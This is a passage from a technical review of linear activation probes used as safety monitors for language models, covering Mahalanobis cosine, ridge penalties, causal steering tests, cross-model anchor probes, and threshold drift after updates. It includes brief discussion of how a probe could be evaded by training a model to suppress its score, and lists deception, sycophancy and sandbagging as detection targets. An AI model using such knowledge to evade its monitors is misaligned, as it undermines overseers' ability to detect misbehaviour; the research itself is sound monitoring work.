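The Mahalanobis cosine between weights u and v is the ordinary cosine between the rescaled weights Σ^(1/2)u and Σ^(1/2)v. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that ordinary cosine keeps its value only under rotation and uniform scaling. The Mahalanobis cosine keeps its value under any invertible rescaling, because Σ changes with the rescaling.

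A mean difference is a difference between activations, so it rescales like an activation even when a probe uses it as a weight vector. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the mean difference a pattern and the weights of a fitted probe a filter, and says they coincide only when the covariance is isotropic. We should therefore expect a low cosine between a mean-difference probe and a logistic one, even if both work. For example, Bajwa and Poesio trained both kinds to recognize high-stakes conversations, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.993 on held-out data.

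### Results on 24 datasets

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) first reported how closely the Mahalanobis cosine tracks transfer in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with ten datasets. Five contain true and false statements of different types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The other five are three deception benchmarks, a set of statements made after an instruction to be dishonest, and a set of sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

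The activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A probe trained on definitional truths reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, while a probe trained on sycophantic lies reached only 0.60 on definitional truths. Ordinary cosine was near zero for both pairs. Across all pairs, a linear fit on Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. The researchers argue that the moderate correlation Azizian and colleagues found reflects a weakness of ordinary cosine.

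Directions in which activations barely vary can still affect classification if their weights are large enough, as they are in the Fisher direction. The paper's explanation goes too far in saying that such directions cannot matter. In its own plots, true and false statements are mixed together along the two leading principal components, so the signal lies in directions with less variance. The Mahalanobis cosine handles this correctly because it takes into account both the weight on each direction and the variance along it.

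In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) extended the test to three models and 24 datasets: the ten truthfulness datasets, six on gender classification and eight on general language tasks such as sentiment and topic. They split each target dataset in half, using one half to train a reference probe and estimate Σ, and the other to measure the AUROC of probes trained on other datasets. The table gives the R² of a straight-line fit to AUROC.

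| Model and task | Ordinary cosine | Variances only | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, truthfulness | 0.441 | 0.438 | 0.980 |
| Llama-70B, gender | 0.723 | 0.675 | 0.976 |
| Llama-70B, general language tasks | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.936 |
| Llama-8B, truthfulness | 0.530 | 0.438 | 0.935 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.656 | 0.717 | 0.994 |

The Llama-70B figures are for layer 33. At layers 20, 50 and 65, using the full covariance gave values between 0.963 and 0.990 on truthfulness. The middle column shows results with all covariances set to zero, which is equivalent to standardizing each coordinate and then taking an ordinary cosine. This helped only on Qwen, and only slightly. As with the factual-error probes, most of the problem comes from correlations between coordinates.

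### Why the relationship is nearly a straight line

Ying and colleagues derive the relationship from the transferred probe's signal-to-noise ratio, s, on the target data. If the scores in each class are Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), an S-shaped curve in s.

The Mahalanobis cosine is another S-shaped curve. Let δ be the difference between the target's class averages and Σ_w the covariance within each class. With balanced classes, each class average lies δ/2 from the overall mean, so the total covariance is

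Σ = Σ_w + δδᵀ/4

Take the target's Fisher direction, v = Σ_w⁻¹δ, as the reference probe, and let z be its SNR, the highest that any linear probe can reach. Scale the transferred probe w so that its scores have a variance of 1 within each class, which makes w·δ equal to s. The three parts of the cosine are then

wᵀΣv = s(1 + z²/4)

wᵀΣw = 1 + s²/4

vᵀΣv = z²(1 + z²/4)

and together they give

cos_Σ(w, v) = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

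When z is large, this is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both curves rise steeply near s = 0 and flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. The line through the centre has a slope of 1/√π, or about 0.564.

| SNR (s) | Mahalanobis cosine, large z | AUROC | AUROC predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
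| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Negative values mirror these, so a cosine of −0.45 predicts an AUROC of 0.24, which would mean the probe is inverted. The scores don't have to be exactly Gaussian. In simulations with heavy-tailed and skewed data, the earlier paper still found an R² of at least 0.957.

A large z also makes the result less surprising. If the reference probe separates the classes by 20 standard deviations, its score is almost constant within each class, so correlating another probe's scores with it is almost the same as correlating them with the labels. For balanced classes separated by s standard deviations, the correlation between score and label is exactly s/√(4 + s²). The Mahalanobis cosine and the AUROC therefore both measure how well the transferred probe separates the classes, each on a different half of the target data.

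The measured values of z ranged from 22 to 2,725, and overfitting probably accounts for much of their size. The training halves had fewer examples than the activations had coordinates, so the estimated within-class covariance has no variance in many directions. The probes' AUROC on their own datasets exceeded 0.95, but an AUROC of 0.95 requires an SNR of only 2.3.

### When the line breaks down

If the within-class covariance replaces the total covariance, the cosine becomes s/z, which no longer flattens, so the AUROC curve still bends. On the Llama-70B truthfulness data, this change reduced R² from 0.98 to 0.83.

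Using mean-difference probes reduced it to 0.79. The two-coordinate example from the previous section shows how a mean-difference reference can go wrong. A factual error raises both coordinates by 1, and their standard deviations are 10 and 0.5.

| Transferred probe | AUROC | Cosine with Fisher direction | Cosine with mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the noisy coordinate | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.998 |
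| Reads only the quiet coordinate | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.11 |

The mean-difference probe's score is mostly noise from the first coordinate, so the probe that agrees with it best is nearly useless. The Mahalanobis cosine correctly measures the agreement between the two probes, but agreement with a bad reference probe is not evidence of accuracy.

A single line also fits poorly across weakly separable tasks, because the slope depends on z when z is small. The slope is about 0.25 for a z of 1 and 0.40 for a z of 2. When Ying and colleagues simulated tasks with z between 0.1 and 2, a single line through all of them had an R² of 0.666, although each task fit its own line closely.

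Class imbalance matters most for monitoring, where misbehaviour is rare. If a share π of the examples is positive, π(1 − π) replaces the factor of 1/4 in the formula. Suppose 1% of the target data is positive and a probe has an SNR of 2. Its AUROC is still 0.92, but its Mahalanobis cosine falls from 0.71 to about 0.20. At that cosine, the line for balanced data would predict an AUROC of 0.61. In simulations with positive shares from 50% down to 0.4%, R² was 0.84. Balancing the sample before estimating Σ avoids this problem if there are enough positive examples.

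### Transfer without target labels

The reference probe needs labelled examples from the target distribution. A developer who has them can measure the candidate probe's AUROC directly. No such examples exist for misbehaviour that nobody has yet observed, so the Mahalanobis cosine cannot predict whether a monitor for it will work. Ying and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels and suggest finding the reference direction with an unsupervised method, which they did not test. An unsupervised method would still require target activations that include the misbehaviour.

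Comparing two existing probes requires no labels, because the activation covariance Σ can be estimated from ordinary traffic. If their scores have a correlation of 0.99 on that traffic, running both adds little, although this doesn't show that either one detects anything.

Poor transfer is also only weak evidence that two kinds of falsehood share no direction. In the earlier paper, probes trained on the basic truth types scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on statements made under the dishonesty instruction, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Azizian and colleagues' results are compatible with this. A single probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than a separate probe for each, while leaving out the target task caused large losses. A shared direction may exist, but training without data from the target often fails to identify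 it.

Further training of a model can make a truthfulness probe transfer less well. Ying and colleagues applied probes for basic, non-ethical truth types to sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. The Qwen models showed this pattern only when the probes had a stronger L2 penalty.

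Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find a transferable direction without target data. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other deception datasets. They first used target labels to choose 8 to 15 principal components of the training activations, which showed how much a better choice of components could improve transfer. Then, without target data, they had a language model describe each of the top 100 components from its highest- and lowest-scoring training examples and rate how well it should generalize. They kept the 19 highest-rated components.

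| Target | All directions | Components chosen by description | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Using descriptions closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, the target least like the training data. On a third dataset, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Choosing the 19 components with the most variance worked much worse on both targets in the table. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred about as poorly as the full probe.

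## Probe directions that the model does not use

Correcting for anisotropy gives more weight to directions along which activations vary little. Some of these low-variance directions carry signal that higher-variance ones would otherwise obscure, but many carry only noise. A probe that overcorrects can fit its training data very well and still point in a direction that has no influence on the model's output. Researchers check for this with causal tests, in which they change an activation along the probe's direction and measure whether the output changes.

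### How a penalty limits the weight on quiet directions

Ridge regression is linear regression with an L2 penalty of strength λ. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that it gives to each principal component of the activations. Center the activations and the target, and let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one component and fⱼ the target value. Principal components are uncorrelated, so the loss splits into a separate problem for each one:

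L(w) = Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples, n, gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

Without a penalty, a component's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. Even a component unrelated to the target has some covariance with it in a finite sample, typically about σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z is the component's standard deviation and σ_f is the target's. Its weight is therefore about σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero.

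Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. Component A has a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target. Component B has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the target.

| Penalty | Weight on A | Typical weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| λ = 10,000 | 0.049 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the useless component gets 22 times the weight of the useful one. Adding the penalty reverses this, so the useful component gets about 550 times the weight of the useless one.

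One component like B barely affects the score because its coordinate is so small. But 4,000 such components together would appear to explain about half of the training-data variance that A leaves unexplained, though they would not help predict new examples. They would also almost entirely determine the weight vector's direction.

For a target of 0 or 1, such as a class label, cov(z, f) is proportional to the difference between the class means along the component. The direction found by ridge regression on labels is therefore the Fisher direction at λ = 0 and approaches the mean-difference direction as λ grows.

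### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts, each a person's name followed by "was born in 19". They trained probes to predict the birth year, scaled to a variance of 1, from the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name.

For the causal test, they replaced the coordinate along the probe's direction in the model's representation of one person with the coordinate from a second person's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move to the second person's. They compared the probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction on the outcomes of such swaps, not on how well it predicts the year.

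| Direction | Fitting error | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The swap errors are in squared decades. The unpenalized probe fitted the data best, but its swap error of 13.7 was the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe and DAS roughly halved that error, but their predictions were still typically off by more than two and a half decades.

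The ridge probe put little weight on the first principal component, even though that component's variance of 25,570 was about 6,700 times the variance along the probe's own direction. However, Emneby and colleagues chose the probe's penalty using the swap test, so the result does not show that a penalty chosen for accuracy would work as well.

The fits in the table had no train/test split, so 0.067 measures fit, not prediction. In a separate check that used 80% of the data for training, the unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the held-out 20%, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Ordinary validation would therefore have shown that the unpenalized probe was overfitting.

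Some of the discarded directions did carry information about birth year, however. For least squares with roughly Gaussian data, the error achievable with unlimited data is the geometric mean of the training and test errors. The training error of 0.05 and test error of 0.38 therefore suggest that an unpenalized probe with unlimited data would reach an error of about 0.14, half the ridge probe's. Emneby and colleagues also found that 120 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year more than three standard errors from zero, when chance would produce about 11.

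A probe can do well in validation and still fail the causal test. Emneby and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, the model has to track the probability of each state, and the probes read those probabilities. On held-out sequences, the unpenalized probe's error was 0.00043, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe, but steering with the unpenalized probe had almost no effect on the output. In the main fit, 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight was on a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error.

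The swap test favours directions with more variance, because two people's coordinates differ more along them. In Llama, a swap along the ridge direction moved activations about 13 times as far as one along the unpenalized direction. A null result could therefore mean that the model ignores the direction, or that natural differences along it are too small to matter. To check whether some combination of quiet components had an effect, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search for an effective direction among the 100 components with the largest unpenalized weights. It found none, but those components accounted for only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight.

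### Filters and patterns

As the earlier example of correlated noise showed, even a perfect probe can put weight on a coordinate that contains none of the signal. The distinction between filters and patterns goes back to *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In one of its examples, one sensor records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The filter (1, −1) isolates the signal, but the signal appears only in the first sensor, so its pattern is (1, 0).

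A filter w can be converted into the corresponding pattern a by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data:

a ∝ Σw

If the signal has variance 1 and the heartbeat has variance 9, then Σ has rows (10, 9) and (9, 9), and Σ(1, −1) = (1, 0), as expected. The pattern for the Fisher direction, Σ_w⁻¹δ, is the mean difference δ.

We use a filter to read a signal and a pattern to change it. Adding the pattern, (1, 0), to the sensor readings has the same effect as increasing the signal by 1. Adding the filter, (1, −1), has the same effect as increasing the signal by 2 and reducing the unrelated heartbeat by 1.

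In the birth-year experiment, Emneby and colleagues moved activations along the probe's weights rather than along the pattern, so a probe that reads a real signal and uses other directions to cancel noise could also fail their test. The jump in held-out error shows that overfitting was a large part of the problem in Llama. But the small transformer's probe predicted new sequences well, so its failure is weaker evidence that the model ignores the information the probe reads.

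### Where probing and steering work best

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between the two extremes:

w = (Σ_w + λI)⁻¹δ, scaled to length 1

Ridge regression on class labels produces these same directions, apart from how λ is scaled. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. Suppose the class difference is equal along two components, one with a variance of 100τ and one with 0.01τ. The full correction gives the low-variance component 10,000 times as much weight as the high-variance one. This ratio falls to 100 at λ = τ and to 2 at λ = 100τ. The mean difference weights both components equally.

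The researchers tested 13 values of λ, along with the mean difference, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The probes had to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and positive from negative Yelp reviews. To test steering, the researchers added each direction to the activations and measured how much the model shifted towards true answers or positive words. They compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated sentences, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more.

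| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 76% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 79% |
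| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89.

A simple model in which only the part of the push along the mean difference affects behaviour accounts for much of this. In that model, a direction's steering effect depends on its cosine with the mean difference. For the probes at λ = τ, that cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The prediction matched the shape of the steering curves well, but underestimated the effect in Gemma and for some sentiment directions.

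Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers per model with fewer values of λ. Steering favoured the mean-difference side in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The count overstates the evidence, because the 60 combinations come from only six pairs of model and concept. In four of the 59, the best ranges for probing and steering overlapped. At several layers, the mean difference hardly affected truthfulness, so comparing steering directions there means little.

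It is less clear whether an intermediate direction steers better than the mean difference. For sentiment, one steered 27–56% better, but the probes had read up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same text, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. In the matched truthfulness test on Gemma, the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had become much less effective. In all six cases, the best range for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best range for probing was.

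### Removing a direction instead of adding to it

Steering can show that a direction changes a behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on it. A small independent study, posted on a forum in June 2026, tested for this dependence by removing the component along a probe's direction from every activation. If the behaviour depends on that direction, it should become rarer.

The study covered refusal and sycophancy in a few open models. It compared the plain mean difference with a version computed after removing the largest principal component of the variation within each class. (The study calls this step whitening, but it removes one component and leaves the others unscaled.)

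| Model and behaviour | Cosine between the two versions | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, refusal | 0.54 | repaired the direction |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | 1.00 | none |
| Llama-3, refusal | at least 0.92 | slightly harmful |

In Gemma-2, removing the plain mean difference raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the corrected version lowered it by 17. A likely reason is that the largest component reflected something like prompt length or formality, which happened to differ between the two classes. A limited correction can therefore bring a probe closer to a direction the model uses, even though a full correction can move it further away.

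The author proposes using the corrected version whenever the cosine is below 0.80, but chose that cutoff on the same data used to evaluate it. Removal tests can also miss a direction that the model uses, because later layers may reconstruct the removed information.

### The causal inner product and its control test

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, relate reading and steering through the model's vocabulary. A model stores an unembedding vector u_y for each word y and computes the word's probability from the final activation h:

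P(y) ∝ exp(h·u_y)

Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged but generally changes the cosines. Park and colleagues conclude that the training objective does not determine which cosine is meaningful, so another principle is needed to choose one.

Their principle is that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, should be perpendicular. They assume that if a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept says nothing about its value for the other. This leaves a family of possible inner products, from which they choose the simplest:

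⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors. They call it a causal inner product. It is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors and taking an ordinary dot product. If u is the direction that reads a concept, C⁻¹u is the direction that steers it. This resembles the conversion from filter to pattern, but the two give the same steering direction for every u only if the activation covariance is proportional to C⁻¹.

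Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2-7B. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the vector differences between words that differ in that concept pointed in a shared direction. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. Adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" more likely than "king", but did not make a capitalized "King" more likely than "king".

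The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than the steering results, since random vectors with thousands of coordinates are also nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum critique of this paper and of a follow-up, reports that directions are perpendicular almost everywhere, including where they should not be. Park and colleagues also do not cover intermediate layers, which most monitors read.

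Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the particular directions in C matter. They tried to map concept directions from one language to another by rotating one language's vectors to match the other's, with and without whitening by the unembedding covariance. As a control, they whitened with fake covariance matrices with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real covariance beat plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with the fake matrices beat it in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95).

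The result does not support the causal inner product, but it does not strongly refute it either. Real whitening was hardly better than no whitening, so there was almost no benefit for the control to explain. The experiment also measured how well directions transfer between languages, not how well they work for detection. A developer who finds that whitening improves a monitor could use the same control to check whether the gain depends on the measured directions.

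Acharya and colleagues also found that concept directions in activations lie disproportionately along the low-variance directions of the unembedding covariance. In three of five models, adding the low-variance part of a concept vector disturbed the model's predictions less than adding the high-variance part. A model may therefore still use low-variance directions. This does not contradict the birth-year experiment, because a direction can have low variance across the unembedding vectors and high variance across activations.

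### Does a detector need a direction that the model uses?

A monitor arguably doesn't need a probe direction that the model uses, because it only has to read the activations. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who must know where a brain function is located before cutting, with a brain–computer interface, which only has to decode the patient's intention accurately. A monitor is more like the interface. If deception leaves a trace in the activations that the model never uses afterwards, a probe can still detect deception from that trace.

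Requiring a probe's direction to control behaviour would also reduce accuracy. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the mean difference steered truthfulness much better than the best probe in Llama and Qwen, but was a worse detector. In the birth-year experiment, the direction found by DAS had the most influence on the model's answer, but left 69% of the variation in birth years unexplained, compared with 28% for the ridge probe on held-out data.

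The argument for probing directions that the model uses is that they should be more reliable. If a behaviour depends on activity along a direction, it cannot easily occur without that activity, whereas a correlation with an unused direction may hold only for the kind of text in the training set. A probe on an unused direction should also be easier to evade, because an attacker could train the model to keep the probe's score low without changing anything the model relies on. Suppressing a direction the model uses would tend to disrupt the behaviour itself.

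This argument is plausible but largely untested. Emneby and colleagues did not test their probes on a different kind of prompt, Sadeghi and Becker did not test theirs on other truthfulness data, and neither study examined evasion. Causal test results are also easy to overstate. Many directions will change the output if the push along them is large enough, and if a model stores the same information in several places, removing one copy may have no visible effect.

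For a monitor that only raises alarms, accuracy on held-out data, preferably from a different source than the training data, is therefore the more important requirement. A causal test adds useful evidence, but it should be applied to the probe's pattern as well as its weights, because weights that detect the target well can still fail it. Testing the pattern alone is also not enough, because the pattern of an unpenalized regression probe, computed from the training data, is each coordinate's covariance with the target, however badly the probe has overfitted.

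A system that also intervenes can use one direction to detect and another to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tried this on PopQA. They used a probe to flag questions that the model probably could not answer, and steered only those towards "I don't know" along the mean difference. They compared this with steering every question at a strength that lost the same number of correct answers.

| Model | Uncertain errors turned into "I don't know", flagged questions only | Same, all questions steered |
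|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29 points | 25 points |
| Qwen | 25 points | 12 points |
| Gemma | 17 points | 15 points |

In Llama, flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about its first answer token preserved more of the benefit than flagging them with the probe, but lost slightly more correct answers.

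## Moving a monitor to another model or an updated one

Developers often replace or fine-tune their models, and retraining a monitor each time means collecting labelled activations again. They can't simply copy a probe's weights to an unrelated model, because a given coordinate in one model has no counterpart in another. Angles avoid this problem because developers can measure the angle between two texts' activations within any model. Cosine works much better as the input to a trained probe than as a score with a fixed threshold, which earlier sections gave reasons to distrust.

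### Angles to shared anchor texts

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angles to a fixed list of 300 or 600 anchor texts. For each text they join the residual-stream activations from all layers into one long vector g, then compute

angleⱼ(x) = arccos(cos(g(x), g(aⱼ)))

for every anchor aⱼ. The result is a list of 300 or 600 numbers, whatever the model's width and depth, and a logistic regression on that list is the monitor. To move it, they run the anchor texts through the new model and leave the probe unchanged, which requires no new labels.

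The safety monitoring tests used BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, where the probe predicts whether the classifier Llama Guard would call the model's answer unsafe. On MATH, the probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. In the trivia tests, it predicts which of two options is correct. Each target model's transfer result uses the probe from whichever other model transferred best. The table gives AUROCs.

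| Task | Ordinary probe | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| MMLU (trivia) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| SciQ (trivia) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA (trivia) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |

Within one model, the angles preserve nearly all of the signal. The gain on MATH may come from the extra layers, because the ordinary probe reads only one layer, 80% of the way through the model.

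Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe trained on one can run on the other. But matching dimensions are not enough for the probe to transfer. Its average AUROC on the trivia tasks was 0.480, compared with 0.940 for the anchor probe.

### Why a mean offset does little harm here

Bakker and Louizos compute angles from uncentered activations and standardize only the angles, using the source model's training data. The geometry suggests why this is enough, but the explanation below is an inference that they did not test.

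Write an input's activation as μ + e and an anchor's as μ + eⱼ, where μ is the mean offset, and suppose that all activations have length R. Then

cos(x, aⱼ) = (‖μ‖² + μ·eⱼ + μ·e + eⱼ·e) / R²

The terms ‖μ‖² and μ·eⱼ are the same for every input, so standardizing the feature removes them. The term μ·e is the same for every anchor, so it cancels if the probe's weights on the cosines sum to zero. With such weights wⱼ, the score becomes

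e · (Σⱼ wⱼeⱼ) / R²

plus a constant. This is a linear probe on centered activations, with a direction built from the anchors. (Taking the arccosine bends the relationship, but only slightly when all the cosines lie in a narrow range.) In the first section's example, the offset squeezed the informative part of the cosine into a range of about 0.09 on either side of 0.91. A trained probe can enlarge those small differences, whereas a cosine probe takes its weights from two class averages.

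Uneven variance remains more of a problem. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. The first direction typically contributes 10,000 times as much to eⱼ·e as the second, because both the activations and the anchors vary 100 times as much along it. An L2 penalty would then discourage the probe from using the second direction, so anchor probes should work best for properties that account for a reasonable share of the variance.

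Long activations could also drown out short ones when the layers are joined. The cosine of two joined vectors is a weighted sum of the cosines at each layer l:

cos(g(x), g(a)) = Σ_l (‖x_l‖ ‖a_l‖ / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖)) cos(x_l, a_l)

If 31 layers have activations of length 10 and one has activations of length 100, that layer gets 76% of the weight. Bakker and Louizos join the layers without normalizing them, so a few layers may well dominate. Their ablations vary the number of anchors, the distance function and the choice of layer, but do not isolate this effect. It probably did little harm on the safety tasks, where anchor probes restricted to one well-chosen layer did no better than the all-layer version, transferring with AUROCs of 0.864 on BeaverTails and 0.820 on Toxic-chat. Massive activations should also matter less here than in averages over a whole text, because the probes use the last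 prompt token or the generated tokens and skip the first token.

### Where anchor probes fail to transfer

Poor transfer on TruthfulQA came mostly from one target model, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. Without that target, direct transfer averaged about 0.78, still far below the same-model result. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly, and across the trivia tests, transfer was generally worse to models that answered less accurately. A developer needs labelled questions to measure that accuracy, so can't use it as a warning sign without them.

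Accuracy does not explain every failure. MATH probes scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. The trivia probes transferred to the same model without difficulty.

AUROC also understates how much detection drops after transfer at a low false-positive rate. At a 10% false-positive rate, same-model anchor probes caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails answers, while transferred ones caught 64%. On Toxic-chat, detection fell from 66% to 53%. These figures depend on setting the threshold on the target model, which requires examples of its safe answers.

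### Ordinary probes after an update

An update usually leaves a model's coordinates similar enough that a developer can keep using an ordinary probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied the frozen probes to updated versions of the models. The updates included quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision; LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small additions to its weight matrices; and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

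| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of probes losing at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three groups of methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% |

The damage depended heavily on the monitored property. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording.

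Larger updates can do less damage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The difference between the average unsafe and safe activations turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompt collection used for training. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88–98% of the class separation, more than the 82–86% expected from rotation alone, partly because the difference had turned towards directions along which prompts hardly vary.

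The angle between two estimated directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) adds that their cosine depends on sampling noise. The paper criticizes a reported cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions estimated before and after quantization, because the report omits the sample size needed to interpret it.

Bakker and Louizos tested anchor probes under updates similar to Duan's. After LoRA or QLoRA training on refusals, ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.048 to 0.081 AUROC, while anchor probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.012. Single-layer anchor probes lost 0.065 to 0.130, more than the ordinary probes. Using angles therefore was not enough to make the probes robust, and combining layers may have mattered more. Testing an ordinary probe on all six layers would help separate the two effects.

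### How a threshold drifts while the ranking holds

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then froze both the probe and the threshold and replaced the model with a later public version. They tested 16 such updates, two of them on two datasets, which made 18 cases. The table shows five of these cases.

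| Update | False-positive rate, multiple of old rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

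In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple of 17.4 is an average over many random splits, so it differs from the ratio of those two rates. The rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

Shire and Kim studied the updates in two groups of nine cases. The first group, in which every case started with a base model, produced eight of the ten increases. In that group, Shire and Kim gave the chat models plain text without the conversation format those models were trained on, which may explain part of the change. The cases in the second group ended with a chat model or an intermediate training stage in its normal format. The rate doubled in two of those cases and fell sharply in one.

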